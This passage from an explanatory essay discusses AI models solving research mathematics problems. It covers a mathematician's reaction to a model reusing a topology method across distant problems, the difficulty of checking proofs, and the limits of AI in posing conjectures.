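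Later data didn't fit the pattern. Leech and colleagues class only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. Gowers also argued that if models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. The October collection appeared two months later, but it covers only about 9% of the problems the model tried.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer, who works near topology, describes how OpenAI's model used a favourite method of his. The method replaces a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary space close up, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. The model used the method and both papers in its solutions to two problems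 that Sauer considers as far apart as possible. He was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

As with the Möbius band, a person had supplied the geometric idea. Here, though, the model recognised that a construction would work in two distant places, while the three systems that solved Schwartz's problem carried an argument over to a close variant. Recognising such connections is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight, and the model apparently did so from written descriptions. The evidence is one mathematician's reaction the day after a release, which is too little to establish how often this happens in geometry.

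The results may also be skewed because some proofs are harder to check than others. In Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, says one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check. In fields where a computer can test an example or check a formal proof, wrong answers are easier to catch and models are easier to train. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results come with a complete Lean proof. Of the geometry results in 机器之心's article, the Mahler and Koebe proofs have one, but the proof about closed geodesics doesn't. A topological argument written without figures takes referees longer to read, so models may get less feedback on such arguments.

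Most of these problems, like those given to the geometry programs, were posed after someone had seen what was probably true. Schwartz's problem included the number √3, and Guth's included both inequalities. Sarkar's did not include the answer, but it could only be yes or no. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete way to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions. In Moskowitz's article, Nikhil Srivastava says a colleague used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good.
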